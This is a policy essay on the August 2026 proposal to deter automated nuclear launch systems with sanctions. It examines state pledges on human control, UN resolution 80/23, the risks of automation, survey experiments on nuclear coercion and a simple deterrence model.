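# Can threatened sanctions deter states from building automated nuclear launch systems?

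## What is an automated nuclear launch system, and what have states promised?

An automated nuclear launch system can launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision once people activate it. A computer compares sensor readings with a set of conditions and launches the missiles if those conditions are met. Nine states have nuclear weapons. According to Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a national leader or group of leaders makes the decision to use them in every arrangement that outsiders know about. The closest historical case to automation is the Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, which could pass launch authority to a lower-level official if it registered a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership. This design is semi-automatic because a human still gives the final order.

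In August 2026, the American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz proposed in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that governments try to deter states from building automated nuclear launch systems by announcing in advance that they will impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on countries they find doing so. To judge whether that threat would work, we first need to know what it forbids. Nuclear-armed states have been making promises about human control since 2022, but it is hard to derive a definition from them.

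### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to warn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send the order. Satellites and radars pick up a possible attack, and officers and computers assess whether the warning is real. The leader hears the assessment, takes advice, and either chooses a response or waits. If the leader orders a launch, the order passes down a chain of command to a crew that fires the weapons. Lin points out that no known system has a literal button wired to the missile engines. People relay the order, and they are also there to stop an unauthorised launch.

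Nuclear command arrangements and terminology vary by country. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in India only a political council can authorise nuclear use, while a separate executive council provides advice. They also note that in Chinese usage "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and technical systems, whereas in American usage it covers the whole infrastructure for planning, deciding and directing forces. Two governments that promise to keep "the system" under human control may therefore mean different systems.

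A machine could take over any of these steps, and few people would object to automating some of them. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former US officials, Chris McGuire argues that artificial intelligence (AI) should be used throughout early warning and detection, but that the president's decision to use the weapons should not be automated. Pranay Vaddi, the other official, adds that software could recommend targets or track which ones earlier strikes have destroyed. Both expect the limits on automation to become less clear once a nuclear war has begun. McGuire thinks machines might then make some later launch decisions, though never the first.

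Machine help is most tempting at the assessment step, which has a poor record. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working US command computer, causing a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a good training tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. Spotting the mistake required information from outside that data.

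The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (July 2026) uses three phrases from the vocabulary of autonomous weapons to describe how much control a human keeps. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a human authorises it. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire without human input, but a human can step in to stop it. With the human out of the loop, no human can authorise or stop it. For nuclear launch, the important boundary is between "in" and "on", because an on-the-loop system fires even if its supervisor is asleep, confused or dead. Such systems exist to respond to the death of their supervisors in a decapitation strike, which kills a state's leaders or cuts their communications before they can order retaliation. A launch system with a human only on the loop therefore counts as automated.

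An automated nuclear launch system does not require modern AI. A fixed-rule program follows instructions that a programmer wrote out in full, such as to transmit the launch code if the sensors register nuclear explosions and the link to the capital is dead. An engineer can, at least in principle, trace how an input produced an output. A machine-learning program instead gets its rules from data, through training that adjusts a vast number of internal values. Lin explains that people generally cannot turn those values back into rules they understand. Schwartz and Horowitz class Dead Hand as a fixed-rule system and think a machine-learning successor would be riskier, since its owners might not know how it was reaching its decisions. Vaddi remarks that a government could long ago have fed a war plan into a computer and left the rest to the machine, without AI. A promise that mentions only AI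 may therefore not cover fixed-rule launch systems.

### The August 2026 proposal

Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a state might automate out of fear, as the Soviet Union did when it built its semi-automatic system. Their newer worry is that a state might automate to make nuclear blackmail more credible. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate in kind is hard to believe because carrying it out would be close to suicidal, but a leader can make it more believable by giving a machine control of the launch. Their one-sentence proposal is that states "could publicly declare they will impose costs", such as economic sanctions, if they gather intelligence indicating that others are creating these systems.

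The sentence appears alongside other recommendations. One is that nuclear-armed states should strengthen their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which would weaken the defensive motive for automating. Another is that governments should seek a multilateral treaty against automated launch and write the commitment into domestic law. NATO members are also advised to rehearse their response to an automated threat and not to build such systems themselves.

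A penalty is any harm that others impose on a state because they believe it is building the system. Sanctions are economic penalties. Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action that a state has not yet taken, while compellence uses one to make a state stop or undo what it is already doing. Schwartz and Horowitz present their declaration as deterrence, which it would be for a state that has not started building. Once intelligence shows that a state is building the system, though, the sanctions have to compel it to stop. McGuire says that only one country, meaning Russia, really has an automated decision system, so for Russia the threat might be compellence from the first day.

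The proposal does not specify who would make the declaration, and a threat from the United States alone is very different from one that China joins. It also does not specify the penalties. "Like economic sanctions" could mean a travel ban on a few generals or a cut-off from the world's banks, and a state building such a system will weigh those differently.

It is also vague about evidence. "Intelligence indicating" could mean a defector's word, an intercepted phone call or a copy of the code. A strict standard lowers the detection probability, the chance that a state which builds the system is found out, while a loose one raises the false accusation rate, the chance that others judge a state guilty when it has built nothing. The declaring states would presumably have little to rely on except national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and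 signals interception, that work without the other side's help. Schwartz and Horowitz call verification, the gathering and judging of information to decide whether a state is keeping an agreement, extremely challenging if not impossible in this case.

It also does not specify how the penalty ends. If sanctions stay in place whatever the target does, it has no reason to dismantle anything, but lifting them upon dismantlement requires someone to confirm that a piece of software is gone.

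### What states have promised

The pledges began fairly casually. McGuire recalls suggesting at the White House in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. He says defence officials found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. A US commission on AI had recommended restrictions the same year. The US pledge went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. By McGuire's account, it went almost unnoticed because the officials drafting the review had bigger arguments to settle.

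Since then, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made statements on the subject. The Arms Control Association has collected the texts, and the table puts them side by side because their wording matters. "NPT" stands for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet periodically to review it.

| Date | Who | What should stay human | Stages the wording reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France, joint paper to the NPT Review Conference | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Warning, decision and execution |
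| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
| February 2026 | India, at the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| May 2026 | United States, report to the NPT Review Conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning, decision and execution |
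| May 2026 | Russia, report to the NPT Review Conference (unofficial translation) | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | Unspecified |

The 2022 allied paper contains the broadest commitment, covering the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. The 2026 American report keeps "informing and executing" but omits "all actions critical to". The omission may mean nothing, or it could mean that one human somewhere in the process is now enough, whereas the earlier text required one at every critical step.

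The Biden–Xi statement is much weaker. It consists of matching sentences in the two governments' readouts, the summaries they published of the meeting. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, considers this a success by the standards of US–Chinese arms control but would not call it an agreement. Schwartz and Horowitz go slightly further and say the two governments have "informally agreed". The readouts also differ slightly. Lin quotes the Chinese one as calling for human control "instead of AI", which, read literally, does not cover a fixed-rule program.

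Section 1638 also concerns only AI, but Vaddi reads it as the most demanding of the American texts in one respect. Its reference to "positive human actions" in execution suggests to Vaddi that a president's order is not enough, and that a theatre commander who later decides on a particular strike must also be in the loop. The section binds only the United States, and Congress phrased it as a statement of policy about what AI "should not compromise".

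Russia's statement is the newest and the easiest to miss. In October 2025, Su and colleagues wrote that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had expressed no clear official stance, and much of the scholarship still assumes this, although India and Russia both made statements in 2026. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes more of the Russian report, including a sentence that calls the approach an "immutable constant". The report describes what Russia says it already does, and the phrase "decisive role" is very vague, so it would be a mistake to read too much into it. Russia has also resisted firmer commitments. In a 2024 comment to the United Nations, it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. In the same year, the commander of Russia's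 missile forces, quoted by Su and colleagues, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which is a judgment about the technology and could change.

China went a little further than the Biden–Xi statement in a November 2025 white paper, saying that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control. Pakistan has said it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

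The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea, the two remaining nuclear-armed states. Israel does not officially acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons, so a pledge about controlling them would be awkward to make. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, which Su and colleagues cite for its provisions on pre-emptive use, also orders an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would carry out that strike.

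Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call all this "modest progress", which seems fair. Governments gave up very little by making most of these statements. A costly signal is a statement or act that others believe because the consequences would deter a bluffer from making it, and a sentence in a summit readout is too weak to qualify. Schwartz and Horowitz want a treaty and matching domestic laws partly for this reason, since a formal public commitment is harder to break. Progress has also been uneven. Kimball notes that the 2023 draft of a US-led political declaration on military AI contained the human-control clause and that the published version does not. According to Su and colleagues, the clause was removed because officials from states without nuclear weapons objected, some of them worried that requiring humans to make the decision to use nuclear weapons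 would lend legitimacy to the decision itself.

### Resolution 80/23

The broadest text comes mostly from states without nuclear weapons. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Its first paragraph "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that the demand also covers fixed-rule systems. The second, narrower paragraph urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems which integrate AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and invites them to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice. Like other General Assembly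 resolutions on disarmament, the resolution is not binding.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Assembly's disarmament committee had earlier voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the nine, must have abstained.

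The United States, Britain and France voted against a UN demand for human control that closely resembles their own 2022 promise. They may have objected to the disarmament language around it or to the invitation to report on their command systems. The vote is still awkward for the August 2026 proposal, because these governments are the best placed to penalize a state for automating nuclear launch. A state they accused would surely point out that they had opposed the only UN text that demands human control.

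Follow-up has been slow. Resolution 80/58, a companion resolution on military AI in general, led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the talks as the first of their kind under UN auspices. Kimball judged them inconclusive. Resolution 80/23 put the nuclear question on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

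### Three hard cases

The Arms Control Association says that states have no agreed definitions of the human role, and that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. These gaps matter when judging whether a particular machine would breach the principle.

Lin describes a system in which the national leader is the only human involved. Computers take in the satellite and radar readings, judge whether an attack is under way, and advise the leader, with high confidence, on what to do. The leader then says yes or no. Lin concludes that this technically satisfies a promise to keep a human in the loop but is hardly reassuring. The leader knows only what the computers have supplied, and people tend to defer to computers, a habit known as automation bias.

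Lin may concede too much. The allied paper of 2022 promises human involvement in the actions that inform a decision. Read literally, this chain breaches that promise, because no human takes part in informing the decision. The chain is probably also contrary to the first paragraph of resolution 80/23. But Lin is right that nobody has settled how far back into early warning "the loop" extends, and an accused government could reply that its officers tested the software and can switch it off. The chain does not breach the Biden–Xi statement, section 1638 or India's pledge. It is also not an automated nuclear launch system, because the weapons are not launched until the leader gives the order. A leader with five minutes and a single source of information may do little more than pass on what the system reports, but a penalty aimed at automated launch systems would still not cover the chain.

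A semi-automatic system like Perimeter is harder to classify. A human gives the final order, so it falls outside the definition, and it seems to comply with a promise about "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which does not specify whose decision. Yet the machine determines when authority leaves the leadership, which is arguably an action critical to executing a sovereign decision, if there has been a sovereign decision at all. Russia's 2026 report refers to strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, which fits badly with a system that operates when those leaders cannot be reached. Schwartz and Horowitz leave it unclear whether their proposal covers such systems. They call Dead Hand "semi-autonomous", but they also use it as their example of what tempts a state that fears decapitation, and their phrase "these kinds of systems" could be read to include it.

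A fully automatic system that a state has built but left switched off is still an automated nuclear launch system, because the definition covers what a system can do once activated. It also falls under the August 2026 proposal, which penalises states for "creating" such systems. Most of the pledges, however, concern control over use. A system that is switched off has not taken any decision away from people, and its owner could describe it as a precaution.

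The owner could also argue that switching the system on is itself a human decision, and this argument would weaken the pledges most. A president who activates the system during a crisis, knowing the conditions under which it will fire, has in a sense decided to use nuclear weapons if those conditions arise. Vaddi describes something similar when imagining a president who gives blanket approval to a strike option and leaves autonomous weapons to find their own targets. If a decision taken in advance counts as human control, even a running doomsday machine is compatible with the Biden–Xi sentence. A promise excludes such a machine only if it requires a human decision after the warning comes in and before the weapons fire. The word "further" in the definition of an automated system refers to this later decision, but none of the pledges contains an equivalent.

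To threaten a penalty, the declaring states would therefore have to define for themselves what they would punish. The most workable definition is probably a complete path from sensor to weapon that needs no further human authorisation, whether or not anyone has switched it on. Kimball similarly proposes keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. Some will think this definition too lenient because it excludes Lin's chain and the semi-automatic systems. It would also let a state build every component and test each one separately without breaking the rules, as long as it did not make the last connection.

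## Why would a state build one, and what would it gain?

A penalty deters a state only if its harm outweighs the system's value to that state, which depends on why the state wants it. The same system could guarantee retaliation after a decapitation strike and make nuclear blackmail more believable. A state that only wants to be sure it can retaliate can keep the system secret from other countries. To use it for blackmail, however, the state has to let the victim know it exists, which risks the threatened sanctions.

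Besides the fear of decapitation, Schwartz and Horowitz see another defensive motive: AI could make conventional war so fast that a state is defeated before its leaders can respond. A state that is losing a conventional war might also automate so that it could use nuclear threats to avoid defeat. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicts that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the more risk it will accept from automation. It adds that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. It also reports that Chinese officials worry most about missing a real attack, while American officials worry most about false alarms. A government with the Chinese priorities would presumably find automatic launch less alarming, but that doesn't mean it would want it.

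### The case for an American dead hand

Very few people argue in public for building such a system. The best-known exceptions are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, who made their case in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, first published in 2019. They worry that faster weapons leave the United States less time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order, a problem they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, a submarine-launched one takes about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes to respond. Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI would then detect an attack, pick the response that fitted it and direct the forces. They noted that this would go further than Perimeter, because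 the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming strike.

The article also offered three alternatives: putting missiles on road and rail launchers to survive a first strike, adopting a policy of striking first on strategic warning, and deploying missiles close to Russia and China so that their leaders would feel the same time pressure and agree to negotiate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) nonetheless summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), Lowther complained that critics had attacked a straw man, since automation was only one of four options.

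Lowther and McGiffin's later proposal, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), is more specific and more committed. Each new president would meet advisers in peacetime, work through a set of attack scenarios and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the stored response for the scenario closest to the attack under way, and the president would still decide. In automatic mode, the system would select the response and authorise the launch itself. The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary. Lowther and McGiffin say the AI would have no decision-making authority, because the president would have made the decisions earlier. But automatic mode meets the definition of an automated nuclear launch system, since no human acts between the warning and the launch.

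The United States would probably gain little from an automated launch system. A computer that depends on the same sensors as the president gets the same late warning, so it saves only the minutes that people spend deliberating. Those minutes are decisive only if American forces must fire before the enemy's warheads land, and a country whose weapons can survive a first strike does not have to. CSIS, a Washington think tank, published a rebuttal which accepts that supporters of automation may be right about the problem but rejects their solution. Opposition extends beyond supporters of arms control. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) also thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The former officials in ChinaTalk's interview discussed why Russia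 needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

### What could go wrong

The objections to the American proposal apply to any builder, and they are costs that a state would bear even if nobody penalised it.

The most obvious danger of automating launch is a false warning. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches, and the warning system gave the report its highest confidence rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) explains that he was suspicious because the number of missiles was oddly low and the early-warning radars had not picked them up. A program could have used those clues only if its designers had thought of them beforehand.

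To guard against false alarms, Lowther and McGiffin propose that several algorithms of different design would have to agree before any assessment moved forward, and that a disagreement would bring in a human. They compare this to the existing American rule that radar must confirm what infrared satellites report. Petrov's alarm would have failed such a test, because the radars and the satellites disagreed. The training tape that caused the American false alarm of 1979 might have passed it, since algorithms of different design can agree about the same false data. The safeguard also undercuts the purpose of the system, because calling in a human uses up the minutes that automation was supposed to save. After a decapitation strike, there may be no human to call.

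A further problem for a machine-learning system is that nobody has data on nuclear war to train it with. Lowther and McGiffin conceded in 2019 that an AI can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot learn nuclear conflict that way. By 2024 they were arguing that existing sensors already collect plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. That seems right for launches, but recognising the start of a nuclear war is harder. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing to strike first can look the same as one preparing to fire back because it thinks an attack is coming. They think a learning system could at best report that something was unusual. A fixed-rule system avoids the training problem but performs badly in situations its programmers did not foresee. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes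 consistency as the virtue of such a system, but the system would also follow its rules consistently when they were wrong.

Hackers could also break into the system, even if its owner kept it off the internet. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet virus to damage Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which was not online. *Out of the Loop*, a working paper by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cites war games that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network chose to do so. Automation would make such an intrusion more dangerous, because false data could then cause a launch without an officer there to question it.

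People also trust machines too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, even though human operators had the final say on firing. Army researchers blamed an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", according to Horowitz and colleagues. This problem matters most in the manual mode, which Lowther and McGiffin present as the milder option. In that mode, a frightened president would have a few minutes to decide whether to follow a recommendation on a screen. In automatic mode, the president would place too much trust in the system earlier, when turning it on.

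Lowther replies that critics expect AI to be perfect while forgiving human error, and that layers of protection, rather than flawless individuals, have prevented nuclear mistakes so far. This describes nuclear safety fairly, but it is a poor argument for automatic launch, which would remove human judgment, a layer that worked in 1983.

### A car without a steering wheel

The case for coercion starts from the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves both die. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows they must swerve to prevent a crash.

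Suppose Russia has seized part of a NATO country and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. NATO's leaders can reason that once their aircraft have taken off, the Russian president will have to choose again, this time between losing the territory and starting a nuclear exchange that could destroy Russia. Almost anyone would rather lose the territory, so the threat is hard to believe. A computer that launches when its sensors detect the aircraft removes that second choice. Bargaining and threats can't change what the computer does, and it is too late for advisers to talk the president out of a ruinous order, because the president gave it days ago.

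Some older tactics work in a similar way, such as putting missiles on high alert, making public promises that would be humiliating to break, or giving junior officers the authority to fire. But someone still has to choose to launch, which may be why nuclear blackmail has such a poor record. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence, because offensive threats are so hard to believe. Automation would make those threats more believable by removing the choice to launch.

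The threat can work even if the opponent is not certain that it would be carried out. Suppose a government regards a nuclear strike on its cities as a hundred times worse than abandoning an ally. On a simple expected-value calculation, it should give way once defiance adds more than one percentage point to the chance of a strike. But it does have to believe that the other side's leader has given up control of the launch, and a state may struggle to prove this about software. An override would let the leader stop a launch that the computer orders by mistake, but the opponent could then bet that the leader would stop an intended launch too.

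### The three experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the coercive argument on British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, which Britain is bound to help defend under NATO's Article 5. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other he announces that AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

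| | Who took part | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, September 2023 | 800 British citizens | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9% |
| Study 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 British citizens | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| Study 3, October 2024 | 117 MPs | About 39% in both versions | Support about 9 points lower with automation |

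Even in Study 1, which gave the theory its best result, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing the line after reading an explicit nuclear threat. Many of them therefore either weren't following the expected-cost calculation above or thought Putin was bluffing.

In Study 1, the automated version included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it in Study 2 because a real system might well have an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant, although it pointed in the same direction. Removing the sentence may explain the loss of significance, which would fit the chicken argument. It could also be noise, and comparing two separate surveys can't show which explanation is right.

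Each MP read both versions, in random order, and automation reduced support for crossing the line by about nine percentage points, or ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. If automation made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. Yet the MPs did not think the automated threat was any more likely to end in a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make retreat easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. If the second is right, automation could help a blackmailer by giving the other side an excuse to back down, even without making the threat more credible.

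Schwartz and Horowitz also asked about mistaken launches, and the answers don't fit the theory well. In Study 1, automation raised by over 13 points the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. That is at least as much as it raised the perceived chance of a strike if NATO crossed. A government deciding whether to give way should care about the difference between the two risks, and automation did not widen it. The MPs' averages in the working paper show much the same pattern. With Putin in control, they put the risk at 38.5% if NATO crossed the line and 26.3% for an accident. With the computer in control, the figures were 39.1% and 28.2%. Giving way therefore lowered the perceived risk by about 12 points with Putin in control and about 11 with the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents might push a target to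 back down anyway. It might, if backing down ended the crisis and got the machine switched off, but the threat in the scenario includes no promise of either.

Two features of the survey design probably make automation look more useful than it would be. First, Schwartz and Horowitz told every respondent that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of automation, but it removed the blackmailer's hardest task, which is convincing others that the threat is credible. In a real crisis, officials would argue about whether the system existed, and some would suspect a bluff. Second, MPs answering a questionnaire face no pressure from allies or pleas for help from the Estonian government, and most would not be in the room when ministers decided. But real fear might also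 make people more cautious than a questionnaire does, so this second limit could bias the results in either direction.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest", which is about right. A leader could not count on these effects to win Estonia. But a shift of nine points might matter in a divided cabinet, and a leader who is already losing a war may accept poor odds.

### What a builder would pay without sanctions

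States that threaten their neighbours usually suffer for it, because the neighbours arm themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to strengthen this reaction. They registered predictions that an automated nuclear threat would make Russia seem more dangerous than an ordinary one, increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant effect on any of these measures in the two public samples, and they did not put the questions to MPs.

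Taken at face value, this strengthens the case for a deliberate penalty. If a state that already makes nuclear threats can automate them without provoking any further reaction, nearly all the outside pressure against automating would have to come from sanctions. The state would still risk an accident or a hack, but a reckless leader may discount those risks.

This finding has two limits. Respondents had just read that Russia had invaded a NATO member and threatened to bomb Britain, and they were already so alarmed that automation could add little. The result also depends on the comparison. In the working paper, respondents first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, explicit nuclear threats made Russia seem more dangerous and increased support for military spending. Leaders tend to avoid explicit nuclear threats, so a vague warning may be the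 more realistic baseline. In that case, a leader who moved from hints to announcing a doomsday machine would provoke a reaction, but mostly because the threat was explicit.

The working paper's results raise a similar doubt about the benefit. MPs' willingness to back down, measured on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.39 when Putin replaced the vague warning with an explicit threat under human control, and by a further 0.18 when the threat was automated. The explicit threat therefore produced about two-thirds of the increase without any new technology. But automation mattered more to whether MPs supported crossing the line, accounting for roughly nine of the 13.3 percentage points by which support was lower under the automated threat than under the vague one. The sample of 117 respondents is too small to rely on either split.

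None of the experiments covers the situation the August 2026 proposal addresses, in which a state quietly builds the system in peacetime and others find out. People would be less alarmed to begin with, so the discovery might provoke a stronger reaction than the surveys suggest. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that a blackmailer benefits from a believable threat at once, while the target's extra military spending takes years to have an effect. Sanctions would also be slow to take effect, which would weaken them against a leader who expects to win or lose the crisis within weeks.

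### Would leaders give up the decision?

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, thinks the worry about automated launch is misplaced. Singer argues that politicians trust their own judgment and would not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine. An elected leader who proposed it would soon lose office, and autocrats would be even less willing because they dislike sharing power. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. A study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions. Singer adds that armed forces want AI for finding moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance.

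Some of this is persuasive, and Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders are unlikely to automate. The procurement evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government is unlikely to advertise for a secret launch system. The point about targets may even be a reason to expect automation, because a simple fixed-rule program can be enough if planners have already chosen the targets.

The argument that leaders are reluctant to give up control is strongest when the system is meant for coercion. A leader who automates a threat during a crisis gives up the power to change course when it matters most, while still alive to use it. Few would do this for a gain of the size the surveys found, and an autocrat who wanted the benefit could try bluffing instead. This reluctance may restrain nuclear blackmailers more than sanctions would.

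The wish to keep control is a much weaker reason to avoid automation when a leader fears decapitation, because a dead leader has no control to keep. The leader must choose beforehand whether a machine, a surviving officer or nobody will retaliate. A ruler who trusts the officers might choose them, as the Soviet leadership did with Perimeter, but Horowitz and colleagues raise the possibility that one who expects a coup would prefer the machine. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes war games run by Schneider in which players who feared losing command and control often wanted to automate the launch. Heads of government might be more cautious, since players risk nothing, but the result fits the prediction that insecure states will be the most tempted.

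The state most likely to build one is therefore a frightened government with vulnerable forces and little trust in its own generals. It could benefit from the system even while keeping it secret. To deter such a government, sanctions would have to outweigh what it sees as protection against its own destruction, a far larger gain than a shift of a few points in British opinion.

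## When does a threatened penalty deter a secret weapons programme?

A penalty large enough to outweigh the builder's gain may still fail to deter. Other states might never discover the system, or might discover it and not carry out their threat. They might also punish a state that has built nothing, which weakens the threat because a state that could be punished anyway has less to lose by building.

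Suppose a government is deciding whether to build an automated nuclear launch system in secret. Let G be its gain from building, after subtracting ordinary drawbacks such as the risk of accidents. Let C be the harm the penalty would add to any sanctions the government already suffers. Let d be the probability of detection, f the false accusation rate, and q the probability that other states impose the penalty after finding the government guilty.

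If the government builds, it gains G and has a q × d chance of suffering the penalty, so it can expect G − qdC. If it abstains, it gains nothing but still has a q × f chance of being punished by mistake, so it can expect −qfC. Abstaining is the better choice when −qfC is greater than G − qdC, which rearranges to:

q × (d − f) × C > G

The left side is how much more punishment a state can expect if it builds the system than if it doesn't. If others are as likely to punish an innocent state as a guilty one, then d equals f, the left side is zero, and even an enormous penalty won't deter a state from building.

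Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, derives a more general version of this result for a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. It reduces to this one if the penalty always follows an accusation and hurts guilty and innocent states equally. Economists who study crime reached a similar result. In their standard theory, convicting an innocent person damages deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012).

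The figures below are illustrative and in arbitrary units. In every row q is 0.5, so other states carry out their threat half the time.

| Situation | G | C | d | f | Expected extra penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection | 10 | 40 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | Builds |
| Better detection | 10 | 40 | 0.6 | 0 | 12 | Abstains |
| Better detection, some false accusations | 10 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | Indifferent |
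| Heavy sanctions already in place | 10 | 15 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.5 | Builds |
| Builder fears for its survival | 200 | 40 | 0.6 | 0 | 12 | Builds |

In the third row, the penalty has to be four times the gain just to make the government indifferent. The fourth row resembles the position of Russia or North Korea, which have already lost much of the trade that new sanctions could take away. In the last row, better intelligence would not help, because even if detection and punishment were certain and there were no false accusations, C would still have to exceed G, and few economic penalties are worse for a leader than their own destruction.

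The threat therefore works best against a blackmailer, who has to reveal the system and so pushes d towards 1. It works less well against a government that fears decapitation, for which d is low and G may be very large.

### How much evidence is enough?

Governments cannot choose the chance of catching a violation (d) separately from the chance of making a false accusation (f). In Weissenberger's example, the inspecting state measures an underground explosion and alleges a violation if the reading exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also produces more false accusations. The same trade-off applies to intelligence about a launch system. The standard of proof that deters best is the one with the widest gap between d and f.

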